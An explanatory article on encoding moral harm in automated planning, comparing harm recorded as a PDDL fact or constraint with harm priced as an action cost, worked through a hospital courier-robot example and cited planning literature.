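# Encoding moral harm as a fact or as a cost in automated planning

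## Planning problems, facts and action costs

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A person describes the present situation, the available actions and a goal, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) lists observation scheduling, planetary rovers, spacecraft control, logistics and plant control among the uses. Often many sequences reach the goal, and the planner then looks for the one with the lowest cost, which can stand for time, fuel, money or whatever else the designer wants to save.

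A delivery robot may have a quick route that knocks over a patient and a slow route that does not, and a planner that compares only minutes will choose the quick one. Designers have two familiar ways to address this. One is to add a true-or-false statement, such as "this patient is injured", to the planner's description of the world and reject any plan that makes it true. The other is to leave the description alone and raise the cost of the harmful action until the quick route costs more than the slow one. The contrast is usually called "predicate versus cost", because planning languages build such statements from predicates. This label conflates two different decisions, and separating them requires a few formal definitions.

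### States, actions and plans

The simplest standard model of planning is called STRIPS, after a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute. Its basic unit is the fact, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot is in the lobby". A state describes the whole world at one moment as the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ conceivable states, though in most problems only a small part of them can be reached.

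Actions move the world from one state to another. Each action *a* comes with a list of preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and with two lists of effects: the facts it makes true, Add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, Del(*a*). If the preconditions hold in state *s*, performing the action produces the state

$$s' = (s \setminus Del(a)) \cup Add(a)$$

Applying an action to a state removes the facts on the action's delete list, then adds those on its add list. Facts on neither list stay unchanged.

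A planning problem consists of the facts, the actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can perform in order from the initial state to reach a state containing every goal fact. The goal doesn't restrict any other facts in that final state, or any of the earlier states.

To compare plans, the designer gives each action a cost. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define it as a function *c* that assigns every action a non-negative number, and the cost of a plan π with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₖ as the plain sum:

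$$c(\pi) = c(a_1) + c(a_2) + \dots + c(a_k)$$

If every action costs 1, a plan's total cost is its length. An optimal planner returns a plan with the lowest total cost among all plans that reach the goal. The *Sequential Optimization track* of the 2008 International Planning Competition (IPC-2008) required entrants to return such plans. Patrik Haslum warns in *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* that many working planners do not optimise anything and stop at the first plan they find. So a claim that "the planner will choose" a certain plan because of its cost is a claim about optimal planners, since a planner that stops early might return any plan.

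In this simplified model, every action has one certain result, and nothing in the world changes unless the agent changes it.

### A courier robot in PDDL

Researchers mostly write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee under Drew McDermott published in 1998 so that competing planners could use the same files. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, describe the language as expressing the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates and actions exist and what the actions do. They left out "advice", meaning hints on how to search for a plan. Although they did not have moral harm in mind, the distinction applies there too. The physics can include the fact that a certain corridor leads to an injury, but not that the injury is bad, so the designer has to add that in some other way.

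Take a courier robot in a hospital. It has to carry medicine from the pharmacy through the lobby to the ward, so its journey has two legs. On each leg it can use a long corridor, which costs 9 and harms nobody, or a short one, which costs 2 and injures the patient standing there. A different patient stands in the short corridor on each leg. In PDDL the short-corridor action might look like this:

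```
(:action take-short-corridor
  :parameters (?from ?to - place ?p - patient)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from)
                     (short ?from ?to)
                     (stands-in ?p ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from))
               (robot-at ?to)
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks that the planner fills with objects from the problem. For example, `robot-at`, a predicate with one blank, becomes the fact `(robot-at lobby)`. The precondition with `stands-in` only identifies which patient is in the way. The long-corridor action is much the same, but without the patient and with 9 in place of 2.

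A second piece of text holds the particular problem:

```
(:init (robot-at pharmacy)
       (short pharmacy lobby)  (long pharmacy lobby)
       (short lobby ward)      (long lobby ward)
       (stands-in patient1 pharmacy lobby)
       (stands-in patient2 lobby ward)
       (= (total-cost) 0))
(:goal (robot-at ward))
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

The last line is the instruction to find the plan with the lowest total cost. The version of PDDL used in the 2002 competition introduced such lines, which Fox and Long call plan metrics. They point out that the same initial state and goal can have entirely different optimal plans under different metrics.

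The file lists each corridor in one direction only, so the robot cannot go back, and four plans reach the ward. Two of them use one short and one long corridor, in opposite orders, and have the same total cost.

| Plan | Total cost | Patients injured |
|---|---|---|
| long, long | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0 |
| one short, one long | 2 + 9 = 11 | 1 |
| short, short | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |

An optimal planner returns short-short, with a total cost of 4. The file leaves out the right-hand column of the table, so the planner has no information that anyone gets hurt.

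### Recording an injury without using it

Suppose the designer notices the omission and corrects the physics. The short corridor does injure the patient, so the designer declares a new predicate, `injured`, and adds one line to the effects of the short-corridor action:

```
(injured ?p)
```

The model is now more accurate because the final state of each plan shows who was hurt. Before the change, the robot could reach only three states, one for each place, and all four plans ended in the same one. Now it can reach seven: one at the pharmacy, two in the lobby (patient 1 injured or not) and four in the ward.

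An optimal planner still returns short-short, with a total cost of 4. The robot can perform an action when its preconditions are true, and no precondition contains `injured`, so it can perform the same sequences as before. The goal is only `(robot-at ward)`, so the same sequences count as plans. Each action adds the same number to `total-cost` as before, so every plan keeps its total and the same plan has the lowest one. This reasoning holds for any problem of this form.

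The everyday meaning of the word "injured" does not affect the plan. According to Haslum's guide, predicates in a domain "have no intrinsic meaning" beyond the way actions change them and the initial state lists them. A designer could replace `injured` with `greeted` throughout the file and get the same plan.

A fact can still affect the plan by accident. If the robot needed patient 1 to open the ward door, and that action had "patient 1 is not injured" as a precondition, the planner would avoid injuring patient 1 on the first leg, but only so that the door could be opened. The precondition would not protect patient 2.

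Numeric quantities in the language work the same way. In an example from Fox and Long, vehicles burn fuel as they drive, and their actions add the fuel burnt to a running total. A designer can therefore ask for the plan that uses the least fuel, or weight one vehicle's fuel at twice the other's. The designer cannot ask for the shortest distance, because no action tracks distance. A metric can refer to a quantity only if the model tracks it, which Fox and Long call "instrumenting" the quantity. The courier's `injured` fact has the opposite problem, because the model tracks it but nothing refers to it.

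AI safety research discusses this gap in terms of side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Both of the courier's injuries fit this definition, but so does the robot's no longer being in the pharmacy, so the definition alone does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The paper's main example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory and contaminates every cell it touches with oil, after which a beaver and a raccoon can no longer enter those cells. The model includes facts for the oil, but the goal is only to reach the factory. If the truck drives straight there, the animals can no longer achieve three goals they might have had. The truck could clean up to three cells on the way and cut that number to one, but cleaning takes extra actions, so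 a planner that minimises the number of actions will leave it out.

Klassen and colleagues trace the difficulty to a remark in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects". An optimal planner is literally indifferent between a plan that goes through a corridor full of people and one that goes through an empty corridor if both plans have the same total cost.

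A designer who writes both the model and the goal by hand usually won't add a harm fact and then forget to use it, because people tend to put into such a model only the facts the task needs. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that this changes when a program learns the model from data. The model may then contain a great many facts, and the person who writes the goal may not know about all of them. Untrained users may also expect the system to fill in ordinary norms, such as not injuring people, the way another person would. The paper is a position paper with no measurements of how often this happens, but the courier example shows the same mechanism.

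### Where harm is recorded and how it counts

Correcting the physics and letting the injury influence the choice of plan are separate design decisions.

A designer can record harm in the state, as a fact that becomes true when a patient gets hurt, or attach it to the action, as a property of taking the short corridor. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, allows both by assigning a positive, zero or negative moral value to every fact and to every action the agent can choose. These values need not agree, so an action may count as neutral even if all its effects are bad.

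Their models of two well-known thought experiments show why they want this freedom. In one, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In both models, the single death has the value −1 and the five survive if the bystander acts. But pulling the lever has the value 0, while pushing the man has the value −1. Under a rule that forbids any action with a negative value, the bystander may pull the lever but may not push the man, although each act results in one death and saves five people. The verdicts differ only because the modellers gave the two acts different values. Someone who thinks the two cases are morally alike will say that one of those values is wrong, and the formalism provides no way to settle the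 disagreement.

The other decision is whether harm makes a plan unacceptable, whatever the plan saves, or only adds to its cost and leaves it available. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains a familiar example of harm as a cost, in which the designer can give a robot a negative reward for knocking over a vase.

Either place of recording goes with either way of counting, which gives four encodings.

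| | Harm is a bar | Harm is a price |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded in the state** | The goal also requires that no patient is injured | The plan incurs a penalty at the end for each injured patient |
| **Recorded on the action** | The designer removes the short-corridor action | Each use of the short corridor costs extra |

"Predicate versus cost" usually contrasts the top left cell, a fact that rules out plans, with the bottom right, an action that has a cost. This pairing is natural in PDDL because conditions and goals consist of facts, while costs arise when an action runs. The IPC-2008 organisers reinforced it when they defined a restricted form of PDDL for problems with action costs. That form allows no numbers in preconditions or goals, so a designer cannot write "reach the ward at a total cost below 12". For problems without timed actions, the only permitted metric is to minimise `total-cost`,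 so the metric cannot include a term for who is injured at the end.

The other two cells also exist. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, prohibit both actions and facts in a single system. To enforce a rule against bad acts, they delete every action with a negative moral value from the model before planning starts. To enforce a rule against causing bad outcomes, they keep all the actions and add conditions to the goal. Keyder and Geffner show that a planner that handles only action costs can also handle costs on facts, once the designer adds some bookkeeping actions at the end of the plan.

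Comparing only the two usual encodings therefore changes both where harm is recorded and whether it is forbidden or given a cost, and it is easy to credit the wrong change. In the courier problem, the goal condition "no patient is injured" leaves long-long, at 18, as the only acceptable plan, and so does removing the short-corridor action. Where harm is recorded doesn't affect the result here, so any contrast with a corridor that has a cost for harm comes from the cost. This is partly an accident of the example. Each short corridor has its own patient, nobody is hurt twice and nobody recovers, so the number of harmful acts always equals the number of injured patients. If both short corridors led past the same patient, short-short would contain two harmful acts but leave one injured patient, and a cost for each act would no longer give the same total as a cost for each injured patient.

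## Harm recorded as a fact in the world state

A designer can use a harm fact such as `(injured patient1)` to rule out plans by placing a condition on it in the goal, in every state the plan passes through, or in the preconditions of the harmful action. In the courier problem as it stands, all three lead to long-long, at 18. The results differ if injuries can heal or if a patient is already hurt when the robot sets out.

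### A condition on the final state

The simplest change is to extend the goal:

```
(:goal (and (robot-at ward)
            (forall (?p - patient) (not (injured ?p)))))
```

The `forall` line applies the condition to every patient. (In strict STRIPS a goal can only list facts that must be true. There the designer would give each patient a fact `unhurt`, true at the start, and have the short corridor delete it.)

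A planner tests this condition only in the last state. Suppose the robot can also treat an injured patient, at a cost of 1:

```
(:action treat
  :parameters (?p - patient)
  :precondition (injured ?p)
  :effect (and (not (injured ?p))
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

For simplicity, the robot can treat patients from anywhere. An optimal planner now sends it down both short corridors, where it injures both patients, and then has it treat them. The total cost is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, a third of the cost of long-long. On each leg, taking the short corridor and treating the injured patient costs 3, while taking the long corridor costs 9. The long corridor would be cheaper only if treatment cost more than 7.

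Rewording the goal does not help, because the injure-and-treat plan and long-long end in the same state, with the robot in the ward and no patient injured. Any condition on the final state that one plan satisfies is also satisfied by the other. In this model a treated patient is the same as one who was never injured. That is a fair assumption about a door that the robot opens and closes again, but for a patient it leaves out the pain, the fright and the chance that the treatment does not fully work.

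The original version of PDDL had a field named `:safety`, which also allowed harm followed by repair. Ghallab and colleagues let a plan violate a safety condition if the condition is true again at the end, so the courier could satisfy a `:safety` condition against injuries by treating the people it had knocked over. The field did not catch on, and Planning.wiki, an online guide to PDDL, rates planner support for the group of features that includes it as poor or non-existent.

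### A condition on every state

Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended the language for the fifth International Planning Competition so that a designer could set conditions on the whole course of a plan. A plan with *n* actions passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, up to *s*ₙ. For a condition φ, they define two operators:

$$(\text{at end } \varphi) \iff s_n \models \varphi$$

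$$(\text{always } \varphi) \iff s_i \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n$$

The symbol ⊨ means that the condition on its right is true in the state on its left. An ordinary goal is an "at end" condition. To protect the patients throughout, the designer adds a new section to the file:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?p - patient) (not (injured ?p)))))
```

If the robot takes the first short corridor, patient 1 is injured in state *s*₁. Treatment changes later states but not *s*₁, so the plan still violates the constraint, and an optimal planner again chooses the long-long plan at 18.

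The constraint can go in the problem file with the goal, or in the domain file with the actions, where it applies to every problem. Gerevini and Long intended domain-file constraints for safety conditions and operating rules, which "are not physical limitations" but which every valid plan must respect. With such constraints, the domain file no longer describes only the physics, and the hospital can ban injuries once for every errand the robot will run.

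An `always` condition is checked only in the states before and after each action. If the designer merged "take the short corridor" and "treat the patient" into one action, no state would contain an injury, so the constraint would allow the action. Gerevini and Long saw some value in constraints on the actions themselves but left them out. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala later added them, using the same operators, in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (2023). These constraints let a designer ban the merged action directly.

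### A precondition on the harmful action

The designer can also stop the harmful action from running in the first place:

```
(:action take-short-corridor
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from)
                     (short ?from ?to)
                     (not (exists (?p - patient)
                            (stands-in ?p ?from ?to))))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from))
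               (robot-at ?to)
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

With this precondition, the robot can use a short corridor only when nobody is standing in it. Deleting the action would close the short corridors permanently, but the precondition lets the robot use them again as soon as the patients move. The action no longer has an `injured` effect because it can't injure anyone.

This precondition is what an `always` condition amounts to. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, describe a program called TCORE that turns `always` conditions into preconditions automatically. For a fact *f* and an action *a*, it works out what must be true before the action for *f* to be true after it:

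$$R(f, a) = \Gamma_f(a) \lor \big(f \land \neg \Gamma_{\neg f}(a)\big)$$

Here Γ with the subscript *f* is the condition under which the action makes *f* true, and Γ with the subscript ¬*f* is the condition under which it makes *f* false. So *f* is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. TCORE uses this formula to find the circumstances in which an action would break the constraint, and adds a precondition to the action that rules them out.

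The original short-corridor action always injures its patient, so the circumstances are "true" and the added precondition is "false". The robot can therefore never use the action, which is the same as deleting it. If the designer instead writes the injury as a conditional effect that occurs only if a patient is standing in the corridor, the formula gives "a patient stands in the corridor, or a patient is already injured". The robot can then use the corridor only if neither is true. The constraint already guarantees that nobody is injured, so the precondition reduces to the one written by hand above.

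A designer who writes such preconditions by hand has to repeat them in every action that could hurt someone. If a colleague later adds an action for moving beds and forgets the precondition, the planner can produce a plan in which a bed hits a patient. An `always` condition covers the new action too, as long as that action's effects include `injured`.

Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems from five competition domains, with several types of constraint and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. With an ordinary planner, TCORE solved 311. OPTIC, the best of the three planners with built-in support for such constraints, solved 228, and the best competing translation method solved 235. So a designer who wants an `always` condition does not need a planner with built-in support for it.

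### A fact that stays true

Another way to keep a repaired injury from disappearing is to record it twice. The short corridor makes two facts true, `(injured ?p)` and `(was-injured ?p)`. The `treat` action deletes the first, and no action deletes the second. The goal then refers to the permanent fact:

```
(:goal (and (robot-at ward)
            (forall (?p - patient) (not (was-injured ?p)))))
```

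The planner still tests only the last state, but that state now records whether the robot injured anyone on the way. Short-short with two treatments therefore fails, and long-long is optimal again, at 18. The planning problem also grows from seven reachable states to thirteen, because a patient may be untouched, injured or treated.

Lindner and colleagues mention this device when comparing their rule, which forbids causing harm, with earlier work. Their rule applies to the final state, so it permits harm that the plan heals later. They add that a modeller can also forbid healed harm by introducing harm facts that become true when harm happens and then "remain true forever". Ceriani and Gerevini, in *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs*, use the same device for `always` conditions that a plan may break at a penalty. They give each condition a "violated"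 fact that actions can make true but never false.

A planner should sometimes allow harm that later heals. Every injection a robot gives pierces the skin, so forbidding a permanent fact that skin was broken would rule out all injections, while requiring only that no wounds are open at the end would allow them. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about utilitarian reasoning. If each action had to be justified on its own, a plan could never include a step that makes things worse for a while, even if a much better result depended on it. A designer therefore has to decide for each harm whether repairing it is enough.

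### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni (1994) built this choice into a planner more than ten years before PDDL3, in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, but their examples are more ordinary. In one, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes the irreplaceable LaTeX source files of scientific papers without backing them up. They assume, as in the model used here, that the agent knows the initial state completely, causes all change and can predict the result of every action.

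Their stricter condition is called `dont-disturb`. Let *W*₀ describe the initial state and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*-th of *n* actions. Let *C* be a logical sentence that may contain blanks, and θ a way of filling the blanks with particular objects. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every θ and every *j* from 1 to *n*:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ W_j \models C\theta$$

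Any *f* that satisfies the condition *C* at the start must still satisfy it after every action. To protect the LaTeX files, *C* is set to "*f* is on tape or *f* is a file", so deleting a file with no copy on tape breaks the constraint.

Their planner builds a plan by adding one action at a time, each to achieve some subgoal. Before adding an action, it works out when each effect would break a constraint. For example, `rm paper.tex`, the Unix command that deletes the paper, would break the constraint if `paper.tex` is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses. It can *disavow* the problem if the effect is already true in the initial state, because then the action does no new damage. That fails here because the file exists. It can *confront* the problem if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that condition is false when the action runs. That fails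 too, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It can *evade* the problem by making the rest of the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape. Or it can *refuse* to add the action and look for another way to free disk space. For the courier, confronting would be possible if the injury were a conditional effect and the robot could ask a patient to step aside.

Checking effects this way is fast, and the time it takes grows with the number of effects times the length of the constraint. The impact on total search time is less certain. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer options to explore, which may speed up the search, but the planner may also have to search much deeper to find a safe plan.

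The weaker condition, `restore`, is for messes that the agent may make as long as it cleans them up, such as files it has to decompress in order to read. For a goal *G*, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ \big(W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta\big)$$

A *restore* constraint on *C* applies only to the final state, and the plan may leave *C* false if the goal requires it. Weld and Etzioni rank the requirements strictly, with *dont-disturb* above the goal and the goal above *restore*. An agent should therefore not carry out a command if that requires breaking a *dont-disturb* constraint, but it should carry out a command even if that requires leaving a file uncompressed.

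The planner enforces this ranking in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering restore, then adds clean-up goals and drops any it cannot achieve. This procedure can miss an available clean plan. Suppose the designer writes restore(¬injured(*p*)) for the courier and there is no `treat` action. Long-long satisfies the constraint. But if the planner chooses short-short in the first phase, it cannot heal anyone in the second, so it drops both clean-up goals and leaves two patients injured. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this fault and report that it did not arise in the cases they investigated. They mostly discuss software and kitchens, where, unlike with injuries, nearly every action can be undone.

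They also considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks world states from better to worse, but rejected it because of the computation required. An agent with a utility function looks for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. With constraints, it can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking any. They concede that constraints are less expressive and leave open whether an agent could handle trade-offs without methods that need heavy computation. The argument is weaker today because many strong planners support action costs as a basic feature, as Ceriani and Gerevini note, although proving that a plan is the lowest-cost one is still usually harder than finding one that works. The argument also has no bearing on whether an agent ought to weigh harm against other things.

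### When a patient is already injured

Suppose patient 1 still stands in the first short corridor but is already injured when the robot leaves the pharmacy. The next table gives the total cost of the optimal plan under each condition, with `treat` available at a cost of 1.

| Condition | Nobody injured at the start | Patient 1 injured at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: nobody injured at the end | 6 (short, short, treat both) | 6 (short, short, treat both) |
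| `restore` | 6 (short, short, treat both) | 5 (short, short, treat patient 2) |
| `dont-disturb` | 18 (long, long) | 11 (short, long) |
| `always` | 18 (long, long) | no plan |
| Permanent harm fact, or precondition written by hand | 18 (long, long) | 18 (long, long) |

The `always` condition also applies to the initial state, which no action can change. TCORE first checks whether the initial state violates the condition and, if it does, reports the problem as unsolvable without searching. Someone was hurt before the robot started, so it can neither deliver the medicine nor treat patient 1.

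Weld and Etzioni designed `dont-disturb` to avoid this. It protects only what was true at the start, so the agent has to avoid new violations but need not correct old ones. In their example, certain files must not be readable by others, but the agent can leave alone any that already are. `dont-disturb` constraints can also never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Two `always` conditions can contradict each other, and for the usual kinds of behavioural constraint no algorithm can detect every contradiction.

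The figure of 11 shows the drawback. Because patient 1 is already injured, another collision makes no protected condition false. The planner can disavow the effect and send the robot down the first short corridor, so the injured person has less protection than the uninjured one. Lindner and colleagues note that Weld and Etzioni also accept harm in the final state if it was there at the start, whereas their own rule does not let a plan heal an injury and then cause it again.

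The permanent harm fact avoids both problems if it starts out false for everyone. It records what the robot does to a patient, not the patient's condition, so an old injury neither blocks the delivery nor permits a new collision. But it gives the robot no reason to treat patient 1, who is still injured at the end. In the table, only the goal condition gets patient 1 treated, and the plan that does so also injures patient 2. A designer who wants the robot to treat old injuries and cause no new ones needs both a goal that nobody is injured at the end and a permanent harm fact that must stay false. The optimal plan is then long-long with one treatment, at a cost of 19.

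### When no acceptable plan exists

Now suppose both patients are well at the start, but the hospital closes the long corridor from the lobby to the ward, so every remaining route goes past patient 2. With an `always` condition against injuries, no plan is acceptable, and a planner that searches completely will report that the problem has no solution.

Weld and Etzioni want this result. They say that an agent asked for more disk space should refuse if it can free the space only by deleting valuable LaTeX files. The planner finishes before the robot moves, so the refusal comes while nobody is hurt and people can still act. The staff can ask patient 2 to step aside, reopen the corridor or send a nurse with the medicine. No planner could have proposed these options because they are not in the model. This is a strong argument for refusing when people are available to respond and the goal can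 wait.

The staff can learn about the problem only once the planner has established that no plan exists, which can take much longer than finding one. Weld and Etzioni warn that their own planner may search forever when safe plans are rare. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, address part of this difficulty with methods that learn during the search to recognise states from which the forbidden condition can no longer be avoided. In their experiments these methods often did better than translation or than discarding forbidden states. The TCORE results don't show how well a planner detects that no plan exists, because Bonassi and colleagues derived their constraints from plans they already had, so every test problem had a solution.

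The report also does not give a reason, so a locked ward door would produce the same message as a patient in the way. The staff can run the planner again without the constraint, and if it finds a plan, they know the constraint was the obstacle.

The main argument against refusal is that the goal may matter more than the harm. The medicine might save a life on the ward and the injury might be a bruise. The constraint accounts for neither, since `injured` is only true or false and the patient waiting on the ward is not in the model. Adding that patient may not help, because if the designer also records a death on the ward as a harm, every course of action, including doing nothing, may involve a harm that another would have prevented. This happens in both of Lindner and colleagues' tram cases, where nothing the bystander can do is permissible under the strictest principle they formalise.

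A hard constraint also does not distinguish between the plans it rejects. With the long corridor to the ward closed, the robot could still take the long corridor on the first leg and the short one on the second, for a total of 11 and one injury, or take both short corridors, for 4 and two injuries. The constraint rules out both plans. If the staff decide that the medicine has to get through and remove the constraint, an optimal planner returns the second plan, which injures patient 1 only to save 7 units of cost. To get the plan with one injury, they have to exempt patient 2 and keep the constraint for patient 1. That is easy with two patients and one closed corridor, but in a larger problem someone would have to find out by trial which exemptions make the delivery possible and which of those do the least harm.

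## Harm priced as an action cost

A hard constraint rejects a plan with one injury and a plan with two in the same way. If the designer instead raises the cost of the harmful action, every plan remains available and each injury adds to its total. The price per act, written *w*, is the extra amount a plan incurs each time it uses a harmful action. If a plan π has ordinary cost *c*(π) and contains *k*(π) harmful actions, its new total is

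$$c_w(\pi) = c(\pi) + w \cdot k(\pi)$$

In PDDL this means changing one number. With *w* = 5, the cost line of the short-corridor action becomes

```
(increase (total-cost) 7)
```

The journey accounts for 2 of the 7 and the injury for 5. The model needs no `injured` fact, and any planner that supports action costs can use it unchanged.

### When the robot switches corridors

The robot's choice on one leg does not affect the other, so the comparison can be made one leg at a time. The short corridor now costs 2 + *w* and the long one still costs 9. An optimal planner sends the robot down the short corridor when

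$$2 + w < 9, \quad \text{that is, when } w < 7$$

At a price of exactly 7, all four plans total 18, and the planner may return any of them. The table shows one price on each side of this threshold.

| Plan | Patients injured | Total at *w* = 5 | Total at *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| long, long | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| one short, one long | 1 | 16 | 19 |
| short, short | 2 | 14 | 20 |

At *w* = 5 the robot follows the same short-short plan as at *w* = 0 and injures both patients, though the plan's total cost is higher. At *w* = 8 it injures neither.

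The same reasoning works for any problem. A plan π with *k* harmful actions beats a harmless plan π₀ when

$$w < \frac{c(\pi_0) - c(\pi)}{k}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary cost that the harmful plan saves per injury. A price therefore sets a fixed rate at which the planner trades harm for anything else counted in the total. At *w* = 8, the robot will injure a patient to save 9 units of ordinary cost but not to save 7.

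### When ordinary costs change

Because the rate is fixed, changing the ordinary costs can change how many people get hurt. If every ordinary cost doubles, the long corridor costs 18 and the short one 4, and the threshold rises from 7 to 14. At *w* = 8, long-long now has a total of 36 and short-short a total of 24, so the robot injures both patients even though *w* has not changed. Under a ban on injuries, the robot would still choose long-long.

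The threshold depends only on the difference in cost between the two corridors. If a new door adds 3 to both, the threshold stays at 7. If afternoon crowding adds 2 to the long corridor alone, the threshold rises to 9, and a robot with *w* = 8 that was safe in the morning starts injuring people.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the costs changed. If a programmer switches from minutes to half-minutes, every ordinary cost doubles while the hospital stays the same, so the price should double too. Leaving it unchanged is a mistake, and an easy one to make when different people maintain the corridor times and the price. The same thing can happen if someone adds battery use to a total that counted only minutes, since the long corridor will usually drain the battery more.

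But the ordinary costs may also double because the medicine has become urgent and each minute of delay now does twice the damage. The hospital may then want a higher threshold. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a car passenger's need for urgent medical attention may justify an unauthorised shortcut that a leisure trip would not. Pricing harm gives this result without a special rule for emergencies, provided that the cost of time reflects the urgency. However, the planner cannot tell a real emergency from a change of units, because both only increase the costs it is given.

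### Degrees of harm and unavoidable harm

A true-or-false fact does not distinguish a bruise from a broken hip unless the designer creates a separate fact for each. With action costs, the designer can give each harm a different number. Suppose a collision adds 3 to the cost for patient 1, who would only be bruised, and 30 for patient 2, who has brittle bones. Taking the short corridor on only the first leg then costs 5 + 9 = 14, compared with 18 for taking the long corridor on both legs and 37 for taking the short one on both. An optimal planner therefore takes the short corridor past patient 1, accepting the bruise, and the long one past patient 2, avoiding the fracture. Systems built for rule-breaking agents commonly grade penalties this way. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025), for example, uses traffic penalties of 1 to 3 points.

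Action costs also let the planner act when every option does harm. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) defines a moral conflict as a problem in which an agent cannot satisfy all of its values. Some conflicts depend on the starting situation, while others would arise from any starting situation because of what the agent's actions do. The closed corridor between the lobby and the ward creates a conflict of the first kind. Under a ban on injuries the robot has no plan, and if the staff lift the ban it injures both patients. At *w* = 8, long-short costs 9 + 10 = 19 and short-short costs 20, so the robot injures patient 2, whom it cannot avoid, and spares patient 1. The staff do not have to work out which exemption to grant.

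The price *w* must be above 7 for the robot to avoid injuring patient 1. At *w* = 5, long-short costs 16 and short-short costs 14, so the robot chooses short-short and injures patient 1 as well.

The drawback is that every plan must reach the ward, so with the corridor closed the robot will run into patient 2 however high that action's cost, even if a nurse could have carried the medicine. To make refusal possible, the designer can turn the delivery into a soft goal, which a plan may miss at a stated penalty. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) studies planning in this form. Each goal has a value, the planner maximises the value achieved minus the cost of the actions, and doing nothing counts as a valid plan.

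Suppose the delivery is worth 25. With the corridor closed and *w* = 8, the best plan costs 19, so the robot delivers the medicine and injures patient 2. At *w* = 16, the best plan costs 27, more than the delivery is worth, so the robot stays in the pharmacy. If the corridor is open, the robot takes the long route, which costs 18, for either value of *w*. The planner can weigh the delivery against the injury, which a ban would not allow, but the designer has to justify both *w* and the value assigned to the delivery.

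### No reason to repair

Suppose again that the robot can treat an injured patient at a cost of 1. At *w* = 5, short-short costs 14. Treating one patient afterwards raises the total to 15, and treating both raises it to 16. The optimal planner therefore injures two people and treats neither.

The plan incurs the cost of harm when the robot takes the corridor, and nothing that happens later can change it. This is an advantage over a goal that nobody is injured at the end, which the robot could meet by injuring someone and then treating them. But the total does not depend on whether a patient recovers, so any treatment with a cost above zero only makes the plan more costly. The robot will also ignore a patient who was already hurt when it set out.

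Refunding the price after treatment would bring back the earlier loophole. At *w* = 8 with a full refund, the short corridor plus treatment would cost 2 + 8 + 1 − 8 = 3 per leg, and the robot would injure both patients in order to treat them. The standard model does not allow refunds anyway, because action costs cannot be negative.

A better solution is to keep the action cost of harm and add a goal that nobody is injured at the end. The goal makes the robot treat people, and the cost deters it from injuring them. Because every injury now requires treatment, the threshold drops slightly, and the robot takes the short corridor when 2 + *w* + 1 < 9, or *w* < 6. At *w* = 5 it injures both patients and treats them, for a total cost of 16. At *w* = 8 it injures nobody and treats anyone who was already hurt.

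Even this makes repair a yes-or-no matter, while people care about how an agent puts things right. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers recruited 230 people, all with programming skills, to compare plans for a computer agent that had already caused harm. The questions included which plan they would want in that situation and how well each plan would stop the same harm from happening again. The study assumed that the agent would attempt a recovery, so it shows that people distinguish between repairs but does not test how much they would give up to get one. A price on the original act cannot rank those repairs, because it is the same for all of them.

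### Planners that do not find the cheapest plan

All of these results assume an optimal planner. When Keyder and Geffner tested the planners from the 2008 competition, the most successful optimal planner solved 78 of 180 problems with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Engineers therefore often use faster planners that may return somewhat worse plans.

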